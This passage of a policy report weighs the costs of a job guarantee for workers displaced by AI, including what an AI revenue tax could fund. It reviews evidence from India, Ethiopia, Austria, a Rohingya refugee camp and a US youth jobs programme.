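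In the Economic Policy Institute's *How do our job creation recommendations stack up against a job guarantee?*, the labour economist Josh Bivens cited an earlier estimate by Paul and colleagues that 35 million people would enrol if everyone paid less than the guaranteed wage joined, at a cost of well over $2 trillion. Bivens expected employers to prevent such high enrolment by raising wages, but he doubted that the public sector could manage even 11 million recruits, about three times the number of public school teachers. A recession could double the number of recruits within 18 months. Bivens favours much more public investment, but he preferred to spend perhaps half as much on permanent jobs in infrastructure and early education.

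The same uncertainty applies in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' November figures include about 17 million people who were unemployed, wanted a job but were not looking for one, or could not get full-time hours. If half of them took a $60,000 job, the gross cost would be about $507 billion a year. If a tenth of the 39 million workers earning less than $17 an hour also joined, the cost would rise by $234 billion.

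### Newer estimates from Britain and Australia

MMTUK's *A counter inflationary job guarantee for the UK* (2026) puts the gross cost of its £15-an-hour guarantee at £24.7 to £82.6 billion a year. The government would recover £17.9 to £53.4 billion through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits and health, leaving a net cost of £6.8 to £29.2 billion. These figures are for a programme introduced everywhere within one year, although MMTUK proposes to phase it in over four.

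The British government would recover 65% to 72% of the gross cost, compared with about 40% in the later years of the larger American scenario, before interest. Some of the difference is plausible, because American unemployment benefit usually stops after six months and Universal Credit does not, so each British job would save benefits for longer. The savings on health are less certain, because a hospital with fewer patients from one group may treat others sooner.

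The estimates vary widely mostly because it is uncertain how many workers the scheme would employ. A full-time job at £15 an hour pays about £29,000 a year. Even if nothing were spent on materials or supervision, the lowest gross estimate would pay for about 850,000 full-time jobs and the highest for about 2.8 million.

In Australia, CofFEE (2025), the research centre that Mitchell leads, estimated that a guarantee would raise government spending by A$24.8 billion a year, after tax and savings on benefits, and add about A$38 billion of output. The spending figure is a change in the government's budget, while the output figure is a change in what the whole country produces, so the A$13 billion difference between them is not profit. Judging whether the jobs are worthwhile would require comparing their output with the materials, supervision and time they use.

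### What an AI tax could pay for

A simple formula gives the number of jobs that a tax can support:

jobs = tax rate × taxed revenue ÷ gross cost per job

A 3% tax, the lowest transaction rate in H.R. 10044, would raise $3 billion from $100 billion of AI revenue. That would pay for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each, fewer than one for every hundred Americans who were unemployed in November 2026. If the Work Protection Administration spent its full training allowance, the number of jobs would fall to 40,000.

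Five million jobs would cost $300 billion a year. A 3% tax on AI companies' revenue would cover this only if the taxed revenue reached $10 trillion, roughly a third of American GDP.

Because the bill's rates would rise with unemployment, the next table also shows 6% and 10%. Both rates are illustrations, as are the revenue figures.

| Taxed AI revenue | Jobs at 3% | Jobs at 6% | Jobs at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
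| $100 billion | 50,000 | 100,000 | 167,000 |
| $300 billion | 150,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| $1 trillion | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.7 million |

The rising tax rate would pay for only a small fraction of the jobs needed in a recession. If headline unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, about 3.4 million more people would be out of work, but doubling the tax from 3% to 6% on $300 billion of revenue would pay for only 150,000 more jobs.

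The tax on the $10,000 AI service that replaced a clerk in the earlier example raises $300, so it takes 200 such replacements to pay for one guaranteed job. The tax would have to be 600% to pay for a job for every clerk replaced, as Casar wanted in his May op-ed.

Three things would make the guarantee easier to fund. Most displaced clerks would find other work, and if only one in ten needed a guaranteed job, the tax rate on AI would fall to 60%. Companies would also pay the tax on AI that replaces nobody, and if only a tenth of AI sales replaced workers, the rate would fall further, to 6%. Finally, the government could add its savings on benefits to the trust fund, though some of those savings would go to the states.

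The calculation also explains why supporters of a large guarantee look beyond AI companies for funding. Paul and colleagues suggested taxes on financial transactions, inheritances or carbon. Bivens warned against expecting too much from a tax on high earners alone. An extra 5% tax on incomes above $200,000, as proposed in one opinion poll, would have paid for less than a fifth of their programme. The Levy economists said their programme needed no new taxes, but they let the deficit grow in their simulation.

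### The same people, paid in cash

How the cost of a job compares with the cost of cash support depends on how much cash the government gives. Suppose it gave the single person in the earlier example the same take-home pay and health cover without the job. This would cost about $43,000, made up of $31,000 to match the $17 wage after tax and $12,000 for health cover. The job costs about $53,000 after subtracting the taxes the government collects, or about $10,000 more. The person would stop claiming other benefits in either case.

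The job therefore costs $10,000 a year more, the amount the programme spends on materials, supervision and administration. Over 2,080 hours, this comes to $4.81 an hour, the value of *m* in the make-work test.

A government could also pay unemployed people benefits that are much lower than a full wage. Benefits of $300 a week cost $15,600 a year per person, so the $53,000 would support more than three people. Wray and colleagues calculated that the country's poor families and individuals together needed about $169 billion more a year to reach the poverty line, about a third of what the job programme would cost. They argued that the more expensive job programme would also end involuntary unemployment, raise private pay and provide public services.

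A basic income can cost far more than a job guarantee because everyone receives it. In a German example, FitzRoy and Jin calculated that three million jobs at €12,000 a year would cost €36 billion in wages. Their proposed basic income of €6,000 a year would cost about €500 billion if all of Germany's roughly 83 million residents received it, though it would replace some existing benefits. The €36 billion leaves out materials and supervision. If these added 45% to wages, as benefits and materials did in the costing by Wray and colleagues, the jobs would cost about €52 billion.

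Paying cash only to people without a job would cost less than a universal payment, but $31,000 a year with free health cover would attract more people than the guaranteed job. Some would leave work to claim it, and others would hide their earnings. If the cash drew a quarter more people than the job, the two programmes would cost about the same, since five people receiving cash and health cover at $43,000 each cost about as much as four workers at $53,000 each.

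## Experiments on whole labour markets: the effect on wages

A trial that compares individuals in the same town cannot show whether a job guarantee raises private wages. Suppose a town holds a lottery among 1,000 unemployed people and offers public jobs to 500 of them. If private employers respond by raising pay by 10%, the lottery's losers also get the higher pay when they find work. Comparing the winners' private pay with the losers' would show no effect, even though wages had risen across the town. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare the town with others that don't have the programme, preferably dozens.

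Governments seldom set up experiments on whole labour markets, but they often start a programme in some places before others, which lets researchers compare wages. Suppose daily farm pay rises from 50 to 60 rupees in the districts that start early and from 55 to 61 rupees in the rest. Researchers would credit the programme with 4 of the 10 rupees, assuming that pay would otherwise have grown by the same amount everywhere. That assumption is doubtful if the government chose the poorest districts first. Another method compares districts on either side of a cut-off. If a government ranks its districts by poverty and starts with the first 200, the districts ranked 199th and 202nd are probably much alike, so a pay gap that opens between them is probably due to the programme. A lottery among areas is more reliable than either method, because only chance decides which areas start first.

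Even when a lottery decides which areas get the programme, comparing wages between areas can be misleading if the programme also changes wages in places that don't have it. A farmer just outside the programme's boundary may have to match the pay inside it. Wages then rise in both groups of areas, so the difference between them understates the effect.

### India's rural employment guarantee

Most of the evidence comes from India, whose National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 entitled every rural household to at least 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. The central government set a daily wage for each state and paid all of the labourers' wages and most of the cost of materials. Village councils organised much of the work. A state that failed to offer work within 15 days of an application owed the applicant an unemployment allowance.

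In practice, officials often opened fewer worksites than people wanted, rarely paid the allowance, and paid wages late. Studies of the early years therefore measure the effect of a partial guarantee. Workers who were turned away could not use the option of a public job to bargain with farmers for higher wages.

The government introduced the scheme in stages between 2006 and 2008. Imbert and Papp (2015), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, compared trends in districts that received it early with trends in districts still waiting for it. Private wages rose and private work fell, as the model of a competitive labour market predicts. They calculated that poor households' gains from higher private wages were large relative to participants' gains from the scheme itself. Much of the benefit therefore went to labourers who may never have worked on a public site, at the expense of the people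 who hired them.

Zimmermann (2012) used the cut-off method and found a different pattern. Private wages rose substantially for women but not for men, mostly during the main farming season, and there was little sign that private employment fell. Most public work took place in the dry season, so workers being away at public sites can hardly explain the whole increase. Women may have been able to ask for higher wages because they had another source of income during the year.

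The disagreement over employment may come partly from what counts as private work. *Short-term effects of India's employment guarantee program on labor markets* (2016), a World Bank paper that followed households between 1999/2000 and 2007/08, reports a 10-point increase in wages. Farmers hired fewer people, but they more than made up for this with family labour, machinery and fertiliser, and some switched to riskier crops with higher returns. A labourer who spends a day on the family plot instead of a neighbour's land does less hired work but still works that day. The switch to riskier crops also suggests that the guarantee served as insurance, since a family that could count on some paid work could better withstand a bad harvest.

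### A better-run guarantee in Andhra Pradesh

The strongest Indian evidence comes from a randomised trial in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The state government introduced biometric payment cards, called Smartcards, to improve how the employment guarantee ran. The cards checked a worker's identity before payment, which made it harder for officials to pocket the money. In *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) compared sub-districts that were randomly assigned to receive the cards earlier or later. All the sub-districts already had the guarantee, so the trial compared a better-run scheme with a worse-run one.

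The reform raised the earnings of beneficiary households by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. The scheme's own wages accounted for only 14% of the income gain. A household that had been earning 10,000 rupees would gain about 200 rupees from the scheme and 1,200 from other work. Private employment and private wages both rose, the latter even after adjusting for prices.

Employers' power over wages could explain this, as in the earlier example of the care home that had held down pay, but so could improvements to the land. Public works such as ponds and irrigation channels can make land more productive, which gives farmers a reason to hire more people at higher pay.

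Muralidharan and colleagues found three pieces of evidence that pointed to employers' power over wages more than to better land:

- Workers' reservation wages rose, meaning that they held out for higher pay before accepting a job.
- Returns to land fell, whereas improved land should have earned its owners more.
- Employment grew more in villages where fewer people owned most of the land, which is where employers would have had the most power.

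The last of these is the weakest, because land ownership was not assigned by lottery. Villages with a few big landowners may also have had more landless labourers ready to take extra work. The fall in land returns is more persuasive, since it suggests that part of the workers' gain came from landowners' income.

Spending by better-paid households probably contributed as well. Businesses outside farming grew quickly in number and employment even though they had to pay more for labour, and a village shop can afford higher wages if its customers have more money. This complicates the comparison with a rich country, because wages and employment can rise together either when demand increases or when employers have less power to hold down wages. Only the second explanation would justify setting a high wage floor where demand was already strong.

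Private work fell when India introduced the guarantee but rose when Andhra Pradesh improved it with Smartcards. The Smartcards added little to households' income from the scheme, so they probably took little extra time away from farm work. They could still have strengthened workers' bargaining position, because a public job is a better alternative when the pay arrives on time and in full.

*A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026), a later analysis of the same trial, estimates that the reform affected earnings from the scheme up to about 14 km away and income from wage labour up to almost 26 km away. Private employers were thus responding to the reform well beyond the area in which the scheme paid people more. The analysis assumes that the effect stops at a certain distance from each place, and statistical tests did not reject this assumption.

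### Machines on small farms

The higher wage floor also appears to have encouraged farmers to replace labour. Bhargava's *The impact of India's rural employment guarantee on demand for agricultural technology* applied the cut-off method to India's agricultural census. The guarantee caused a shift of roughly 20 percentage points from labour-intensive to labour-saving technology. The change was largest among small farmers and for low-powered equipment.

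A modest wage rise can lead small farmers, rather than large ones, to buy labour-saving machines. Suppose a machine costs 3,000 rupees a season and saves ten days of labour on each hectare. At 60 rupees a day, it saves 600 rupees a hectare and pays for itself on a farm of five hectares. At 75 rupees a day, four hectares are enough. Farmers with ten hectares would have bought it at either wage. *India's rural employment guarantee boosts demand for agricultural technology*, a research note by Bhargava (2014), describes this effect as a fall in the farm size at which farmers start to use basic labour-saving equipment.

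This supports the worry that a guarantee could speed up automation, at least where a suitable machine is already on sale. It doesn't show that workers ended up worse off, since employment outside farming grew in Andhra Pradesh and some of those replaced by machines could have found other private work. Bhargava's comparison also covers only the adoption of existing equipment, not the invention of better machines.

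### Public works in Addis Ababa

An urban test comes from Ethiopia, where the government launched the Urban Productive Safety Net Program in eleven cities in 2017 with a World Bank loan. It is a public works programme rather than a job guarantee, because local committees select poor households and each household can stay for only three years. But fewer than 3% of the households offered a place declined it, and at full scale the programme employed nearly 4% of all adults in Addis Ababa, the capital.

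A household could work up to 60 days a year for each working-age member, to a maximum of 240 days. People mostly cleaned streets, cleared drains, collected rubbish and planted trees in their own neighbourhood. They worked four or five hours a day for 60 birr, or about $2. The hourly rate was 12 birr, while members of eligible households earned an average of 8.4 birr in private jobs.

Franklin, Imbert and colleagues followed 6,096 poor households for *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (2023), only some of which took part. A public draw in November 2016 picked 35 of the city's 90 neighbourhoods with poverty rates above 20% to go first, and the other 55 waited until the second year. Work began in April 2017, and the researchers surveyed the households again in March 2018.

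The programme did not increase total hours of work. Among working-age adults in these households, public work rose from zero to 4.6% of full-time hours (48 hours a week), while private work fell by 4.7 percentage points from 36.6%, a drop of about 12.8%. More people had some work than before, but the public jobs had shorter hours than the private jobs they replaced.

Unemployment was low among the groups the programme hired from, so that result is weaker evidence against the programme as a cure for unemployment. About 4.6% of working-age adults in the sample were out of work and looking for a job. Among people over 35, who made up 68% of participants, the figure was 1.7%. Most of the others without jobs were studying or looking after a home. In a town where a large employer had just closed, a job guarantee could hire many more unemployed people before it drew workers from private firms.

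#### Wages where people work

Measuring the effect on wages was harder because 55% of workers commuted to a different neighbourhood. A cook who lives in an area without the programme may work in one that has it and get a raise there. When Franklin and colleagues compared people by where they lived, private wages were 9.3% higher in the neighbourhoods that got the programme first. They then looked at where people worked and calculated the share of each area's workers who lived in neighbourhoods with the programme.

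| Where people work | Share of workers from neighbourhoods with the programme | Estimated rise in private wages |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods that went first | 77% | 14% |
| Neighbourhoods that waited | 16% | 3% |
| All neighbourhoods, after full roll-out | 100% | 18.6% |

The researchers estimated the 18.6% from the relationship between this share and wages. The other two wage figures are 77% and 16% of that estimate, or about 14% and 3%. A central neighbourhood draws workers from all over the city, so it would have been exposed to the programme under almost any lottery result. To account for this, the researchers simulated the lottery 2,000 times and compared each area's actual exposure with its average over those simulations, which left only the part due to chance.

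The 18.6% estimate has a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, so the data are consistent with an effect anywhere between about 4% and 33%. The trial also did not observe the full roll-out, as only 35 neighbourhoods had the programme when the second survey took place. The estimate assumes that wages would keep rising in proportion as the rest joined.

If private work fell by 12.8% and wages rose by 18.6%, employers cut hiring by roughly 0.7% for each 1% rise in pay. This matches the earlier example of the competitive town. It doesn't prove that employers in Addis Ababa lacked power over wages, because Franklin and colleagues built competition into their model. They also assumed that nobody moved to the city for the better pay and that firms did not change their equipment. Migration and changes in equipment would both reduce the effect on wages over time, but the survey took place less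 than a year after the work began.

Wages rose mainly among low-skilled workers. The rise for skilled workers was smaller and not statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two groups. People in households that did not qualify for the programme also earned more. Their hours hardly changed, so average pay did not rise only because the worst-paid workers left private jobs.

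#### Who paid for the higher wages

Franklin and colleagues estimated that full roll-out would make the city's poor 22.4% better off. Higher private wages accounted for 16.2 percentage points of this gain, participation in the public jobs for 3.7, and cleaner, better-kept neighbourhoods for most of the rest. They compared this with a cash payment, with no work required, worth the same to participants as the public wage. The cash did more good when they counted only the direct benefits to participants, because recipients could keep their private jobs. Once they included the higher wages and better neighbourhoods, the public work did more good than the cash.

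The comparison covers only poor residents. A household that pays its cleaner 18.6% more loses what the cleaner gains, and a street trader who employs an assistant may not be much richer than the assistant. These transfers cancel out in the make-work test for the same reason as the public wage does. The wage effect is a good argument for public jobs if the aim is to shift income towards low-paid workers, but it does not show that the city as a whole produced more of value than it would have with cash. The case is stronger in Andhra Pradesh, because higher wages came with more private employment.

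Local prices in Addis Ababa did not change detectably when pay rose. Participating households doubled their savings instead of spending more, so the programme added little to demand in local shops. This is weak evidence about inflation under a permanent national guarantee, because the households knew their places would end after three years and had good reason to save.

### How farmers' complaints changed the Indian law

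Employers noticed the effect on wages long before economists measured it. Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* recalls that landholders vehemently opposed the guarantee when it began, and takes this as a sign that they had been using their power to hold down pay. Landholders in a competitive market would also have objected, because higher wages would have raised their costs too. The Indian landholders, however, presented the problem as a shortage of labour at times when crops could not wait.

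A new law now addresses that complaint. A bill introduced on 16 December 2025 proposed to replace the 2005 Act and raise the guarantee from 100 days to 125, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. It became Act No. 36 of 2025, dated 21 December (Taxmann's *Govt. enacts the Viksit Bharat*). Vikaspedia's *Viksit Bharat G RAM G Act 2025* reports that the government justified the new law by saying that rural incomes had risen, villages were better connected and people had more varied ways to earn a living.

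States may now suspend the public work for up to 60 days a year during sowing and harvest. ClearIAS's *VB G RAM G Act 2025*, a guide for civil service candidates, says the purpose is to prevent labour shortages in agriculture. Households are still entitled to 125 days of work but have to fit them into the rest of the year.

The economic case for the pause depends on how much power farmers have over wages. In a competitive market, a labourer's time is worth most at harvest, so a day of path-clearing then is likely to be make-work even if the same day in the dry season is useful. Under a buffer-stock scheme, farmers would have to offer better pay to attract workers back from public jobs. India's pause closes those jobs, so farmers can hire without outbidding the programme. If landowners do hold wages down, as the evidence from Andhra Pradesh suggests, the pause gives them back some of their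 power when labourers have the most to gain from bargaining. Zimmermann's results suggest that women are the most likely to lose out, since their wages had risen mostly during the main farming season.

The new law also splits the cost 60:40 between the central government and the states, with a larger central share for the north-eastern states, according to New Kerala's *President Murmu Gives Assent To Viksit Bharat Rozgar & Ajeevika Mission Bill*. If an extra day of work costs 300 rupees in wages, most states would pay 120 rupees of it, where under the old law they paid nothing. A state short of money would have a reason to open fewer worksites, and households could end up with less work than before despite the higher legal limit. The Act's requirement to pay wages every week would instead strengthen the guarantee, because reliable payment does much to make a public job a credible alternative.

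IANS's *Govt notifies Viksit Bharat G RAM G for 125 days employment guarantee* (2026) reports that the ministry put the Act into force nationwide from 1 July 2026. The Act has not yet run for a full farming year, so its effect on wages is still unknown. If neighbouring states pause the public jobs on different dates, economists could help measure this effect by checking whether farm pay drops on the side of the border where the jobs have closed.

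### From farm labourers to office workers

The Indian and Ethiopian evidence gives some confidence that reliable public work at above the going rate raises pay for similar private work. Rich countries differ from these cases in how much further pay could rise. Most Indian farm labourers and many workers in Addis Ababa had informal jobs, where a legal minimum wage is hard to enforce, so the public job gave them a wage floor that the law had not provided. An American cashier usually has a legal floor already. A guaranteed job at the local minimum wage would add health cover and security but might hardly change the cashier's pay, whereas the $25 an hour in Pressley's resolution would have a large effect.

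The effect on private employment is much less certain. Private employment fell in Addis Ababa and rose in Andhra Pradesh, and there are conflicting results for the first years of the Indian scheme. A government could reasonably expect private employment to rise in a rural district with one large care home, as it did in Andhra Pradesh, and to fall in a big city with thousands of small employers, as it did in Addis Ababa.

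Evidence from rich countries concerns policies other than job guarantees. *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies* (2022) examines German programmes between 2005 and 2018 by comparing regions. More training and more short courses for jobseekers had no effect on a region's overall employment rate. Such programmes can help the people who take part, but some of their gains came at the expense of other jobseekers. Wage subsidies did better. A 10-point increase in the share of people receiving them raised the unsubsidised employment rate by 3 points. A job guarantee creates jobs as well as preparing people for them, so the training result doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests that adding up participants' gains can overstate the gain for the region.

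The results are least informative about office workers who lose their jobs to AI. India's guarantee offered unskilled manual work, the machines in Bhargava's study replaced farm labour, and in Addis Ababa the rise in pay was clearest among the low-skilled. The option of a public job at $15 or $17 an hour gives an accountant earning $40 an hour little bargaining power. But former clerks who cannot find office work may apply for local jobs in shops and care homes, and the extra competition would tend to lower pay there. The wage floor set by a guarantee would limit that fall, so it might mainly benefit shop assistants and carers, and help the clerks only once they had taken the same lower-paid jobs.

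The American pilot proposed in H.R. 7566 could fill some of these gaps, but its maximum of 15 areas is small. The Addis Ababa trial had 90 neighbourhoods, 35 of them with the programme, and its results were consistent with a wage rise of either 5% or 30%. The Department of Labor would learn more from the pilot if it chose whole commuting areas, so that most people who worked in a place also lived there. It would also need comparison areas far enough away to escape the effect, and the 26 km in Andhra Pradesh is short by the standards of American car commutes.

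## Studies that follow participants: what a guaranteed job does for them

Trials that follow individuals can measure what a guaranteed job does for the person who takes it, but not how the guarantee affects private-sector wages. The effect on participants depends on what they would have had otherwise. Someone who would have lived on benefits gains both work and money, so researchers can isolate the effect of the work only by comparing participants with people who received the same money without a job.

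### A guarantee in the former Marienthal

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose one large factory had closed. They found that unemployment had damaged people's daily routines and their hopes for the future as well as their incomes. Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 until March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every resident there who had been out of work for at least nine months.

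In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the pilot, which they had helped to design. Participants began with about eight weeks of training and counselling. Staff then helped them look for a regular job. If an employer hired them, the employment service paid their full labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. Those who found no regular job could join a new social enterprise. All the jobs paid at least the minimum in the occupation's collective agreement, about €1,500 a month for full-time work, which was less than half the local average wage.

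Staff adjusted hours and tasks for people with poor health or caring duties. Of the 39 jobs created outside the regular market by November 2022, 31 were in carpentry, tailoring, gardening or renovation. A few of the jobs suited former office workers. A 60-year-old man with several degrees had sent more than 600 job applications in three years before the pilot employed him to document Marienthal's history with the local museum.

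Everyone who was offered a job after the training accepted it, although refusing carried no penalty. However, people on unemployment benefit could lose it if they skipped the information event or the training, so the pilot doesn't show how many would have come forward without that pressure. Of the 112 people who were eligible at some point, 80 had found a job: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 with a subsidised employer and 13 in regular, unsubsidised work.

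#### The first months

The experiment covered the 62 residents who were eligible at the start. Kasy and Lehner sorted them into 31 pairs, matched as closely as possible on age, sex, education, health, benefit level, migration background and past unemployment. A lottery within each pair decided who would start work first. The first group was due to start in December 2020 and the second in April 2021. A survey in February 2021, between the two start dates, covered both groups.

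| | First group | Second group | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days in work since October 2020 | 53% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | Under 0.1% |
| Benefits of work, index from 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| Wellbeing, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3% |
| Feeling recognised by others, 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Structure to the day, 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
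| Physical health, 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression, 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31% |

Only about 40 people answered most of the survey questions, and Kasy and Lehner tested more than a dozen outcomes, so a result that chance alone would produce 3% of the time is only suggestive. The result for the index of work's benefits is much stronger statistically, but the index covers financial strain as well as Jahoda's latent benefits, and financial strain improved more than any other component. The first group had €392 a month more to live on, and the experiment alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the money.

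Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without the programme. They repeated the survey a year later, in February 2022, when both groups in Gramatneusiedl had been through the programme. Over that year, Gramatneusiedl participants' income advantage over the other towns shrank from about €390 a month to €136 (see the table below), but their advantage in the benefits of work did not shrink.

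| Advantage over similar people in other towns | February 2021, first group | February 2022, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €394 | €136 |
| Benefits of work, 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

If money had produced most of the benefit, the second row should have fallen too. It didn't, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the work itself mattered. Only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, compared with about three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl, and people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't.

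Participants also began to feel better before they started work. In February 2021 the second group rated their social status higher than people in the other towns did, and were more likely to report that their wellbeing had improved, though the two groups' incomes were almost the same. Kasy and Lehner attribute this to the prospect of a job. But the second group had just begun the training, so attention from counsellors may also have helped.

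#### The town as a whole

To estimate the guarantee's effect on Gramatneusiedl, Kasy and Lehner compared the town with seven similar municipalities, weighted so that their average unemployment rate matched the town's over the previous decade. They published the weights before the programme started, so they could not later choose a comparison that made the programme look better. By April 2021 the guarantee had reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of the working-age population. None of the 25 comparison municipalities had such a large fall.

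Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but this is weaker evidence because roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did as well relative to their own twins without any programme. Kasy and Lehner found no systematic rise in short-term unemployment, though *Basic Income and Job Guarantee* (Kasy 2025), the slides for a later talk, lists a small increase. If every guaranteed job had destroyed a private one, short-term unemployment would have risen from 3% to 4.5%, enough for their method to detect. The pilot therefore gives good grounds for ruling out complete displacement, but it was too small to rule out a modest amount.

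At every stage before nine months, when the guarantee starts, unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns. The guarantee did not lead them to stop looking for work and wait for it. Most had little to gain by waiting, because the guaranteed jobs paid so far below the local average.

Over three and a half years, eligible people spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Subsidised jobs made up 518 of the 555 extra days. Regular unsubsidised employment rose by 17%, or only 29 days. The pilot kept people in work mainly by employing them, and did little to move them into other jobs.

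#### The cost compared with unemployment

While the pilot was running, it appeared to pay for itself. INET Oxford's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023) forecast a cost of €29,841 per participant a year, against about €30,000 for a year of unemployment. The final figures were less favourable. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), in the version accepted by an economics journal in February 2026, puts the programme's net cost at €237 per participant a month, or about €2,800 a year, and the rise in participants' income at €102 a month. Kasy and Lehner's brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, published the same month, puts the monthly cost at €220 and the income gain at €153.

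On the accepted figures, the government spent €237 a month per participant, €135 more than each participant gained in income. A cash payment could have given them the full €237. The guarantee was the better use of the money only if the experience of working and the output that nobody paid for, such as a public vegetable garden, were together worth at least €135 a month more than the participant's time. That condition is fairly easy to meet for someone who has been out of work for years and wants a job, but the case for the guarantee then depends on benefits that are hard to price.

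The 2025 draft put the extra cost at a similar €242 a month. Spending on programmes was €731 a month higher in Gramatneusiedl than in the other towns, but spending on benefits was €489 lower, which offset two-thirds of the extra programme spending. The net cost would be higher in a country with less generous benefits, because there would be less to save on benefits.

Kasy and Lehner could not compare the guaranteed jobs with a cash payment of equal value, because nobody in the study received one. Kasy also asks whether the programme would work beyond the pilot. Finding 45 suitable posts in a village where staff know every participant is much easier than finding millions.

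### Work against the same money in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of a job against cash, conducted among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. They could not legally hold formal jobs, and only 11% of those in the study had worked in the previous month. The researchers recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups.

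In 83 blocks, people received a job. Three days a week for eight weeks, they walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing, using picture sheets that required no reading. The work took about two and a half hours a day and paid 150 taka a day, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. In 33 other blocks, people received the same 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute weekly survey. In the remaining 33, people received 50 taka for the survey.

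Hussam and colleagues estimated that the money could at least double a refugee's weekly consumption. But cash alone raised an index of psychological and social wellbeing by only 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the job raised it by 0.21. The difference of 0.15 is the estimated effect of the work itself. Both groups became more satisfied with their lives, but the job did more than cash alone for the other parts of the index, including depression, stress and self-worth.

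The severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among those with jobs. In another trial in the camps, a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which are harder to inflate than reports of feeling well, which people may exaggerate to an employer in the hope of more work.

#### What the work was worth to them

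At the end of the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week at various wages, including zero, and held them to their answers. About 69% were willing to work for no pay. Of these, 77%, or just over half of all the workers, still preferred the unpaid job when they could instead have earned 200 taka for an undemanding activity.

As a rough estimate, the value of working for these people (*v* in the make-work test) exceeded the value of their time (*c*) by at least 200 taka a week, nearly half of what the job had paid. If materials and supervision cost less than that, employing them would have done more good than giving them cash, even if nobody used the data they collected.

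An employer could also exploit people who are willing to work for nothing. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a summary of the trial, concludes that they need legal protection such as a wage floor. Participants' willingness to work unpaid also shows that they understood what the job did for them. They would have chosen to work without a paternalistic government steering them towards it, if someone had been allowed to employ them.

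#### Why it helped

Hussam and colleagues found the clearest evidence for one explanation of the gains, which is that workers felt more valuable to their families. They found little evidence that social contact or the job's usefulness to the community explained the gains, and the job did not change how people spent the rest of their day. In Gramatneusiedl, people also felt more recognised by others, while the improvement in daily structure was small and uncertain. Both studies fit the idea that a job helps largely by changing a person's standing with others. A guaranteed job might therefore lose much of its value to the worker if neighbours regarded it as pointless.

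Depression fell among men who received work but rose slightly among those who received only cash. Among women, it fell moderately with either. Standing within the family may also explain this difference. In a conservative community where people expect men to provide for the household, receiving money without a job may have reminded some men that they had lost that role.

The camp is an extreme setting, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results elsewhere. A laid-off accountant can look for another job, study or volunteer, none of which was easy in the camp. The refugees also worked only seven or eight hours a week. If the first few hours of work bring most of the psychological benefit, a 40-hour job would take five times as much time without helping five times as much. In that case, a government could offer part-time guaranteed jobs alongside partial benefit payments.

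#### Cash in a richer setting

From 2021, a German trial of cash payments gave €1,200 a month for three years to 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and were not on benefits for the long-term unemployed. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports large improvements in mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, many of which outlasted the payments. By contrast, Kasy and Lehner found no clear effect of the guaranteed jobs on anxiety or depression, although their sample was too small to rule one out.

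About 84% of the German recipients had jobs, so they already had colleagues and a routine, and the cash gave them more control over their lives. The refugees had plenty of free time and nothing to do with it. The two trials suggest that whether a job or cash helps more depends on what a person lacks, so a government might reasonably let people who lose their jobs to AI choose between the two. The German payments were also unusually large and lasted for years. Several recent guaranteed income trials in the United States and Canada found weaker effects on mental health or none.

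### American teenagers with a right to a job

From 1978 to 1981, the Youth Incentive Entitlement Pilot Projects guaranteed minimum-wage jobs to eligible teenagers throughout 17 places in the United States. The offer was open to every 16- to 19-year-old who came from a poor family and had not finished high school. The jobs were part-time during the school year and full-time in summer. Participants had to stay in school or return to it, a condition that most proposals for adults leave out.

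Judith Gueron's *Lessons from a Job Guarantee* (1984) reports that the projects employed about 76,000 young people, and that more than half of those eligible in the areas studied took part. Unemployment among poor teenagers, especially black teenagers, was very high, and the high participation is strong evidence that many of them wanted work but nobody would hire them. Assessors who visited the worksites judged most of them adequate or better.

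Researchers compared four of the areas with four similar places. Many more teenagers worked where the guarantee applied, but it did not lead more of them to finish school, which had been one of its main aims. The take-up matters more for a later job guarantee than the schooling result, because it shows that local bodies could create ordinary entry-level jobs quickly and on a large scale. However, teenagers working part-time after school are easier to place than adults who need a full wage, and after-school jobs are not expected to replace a career.

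### After the job ends

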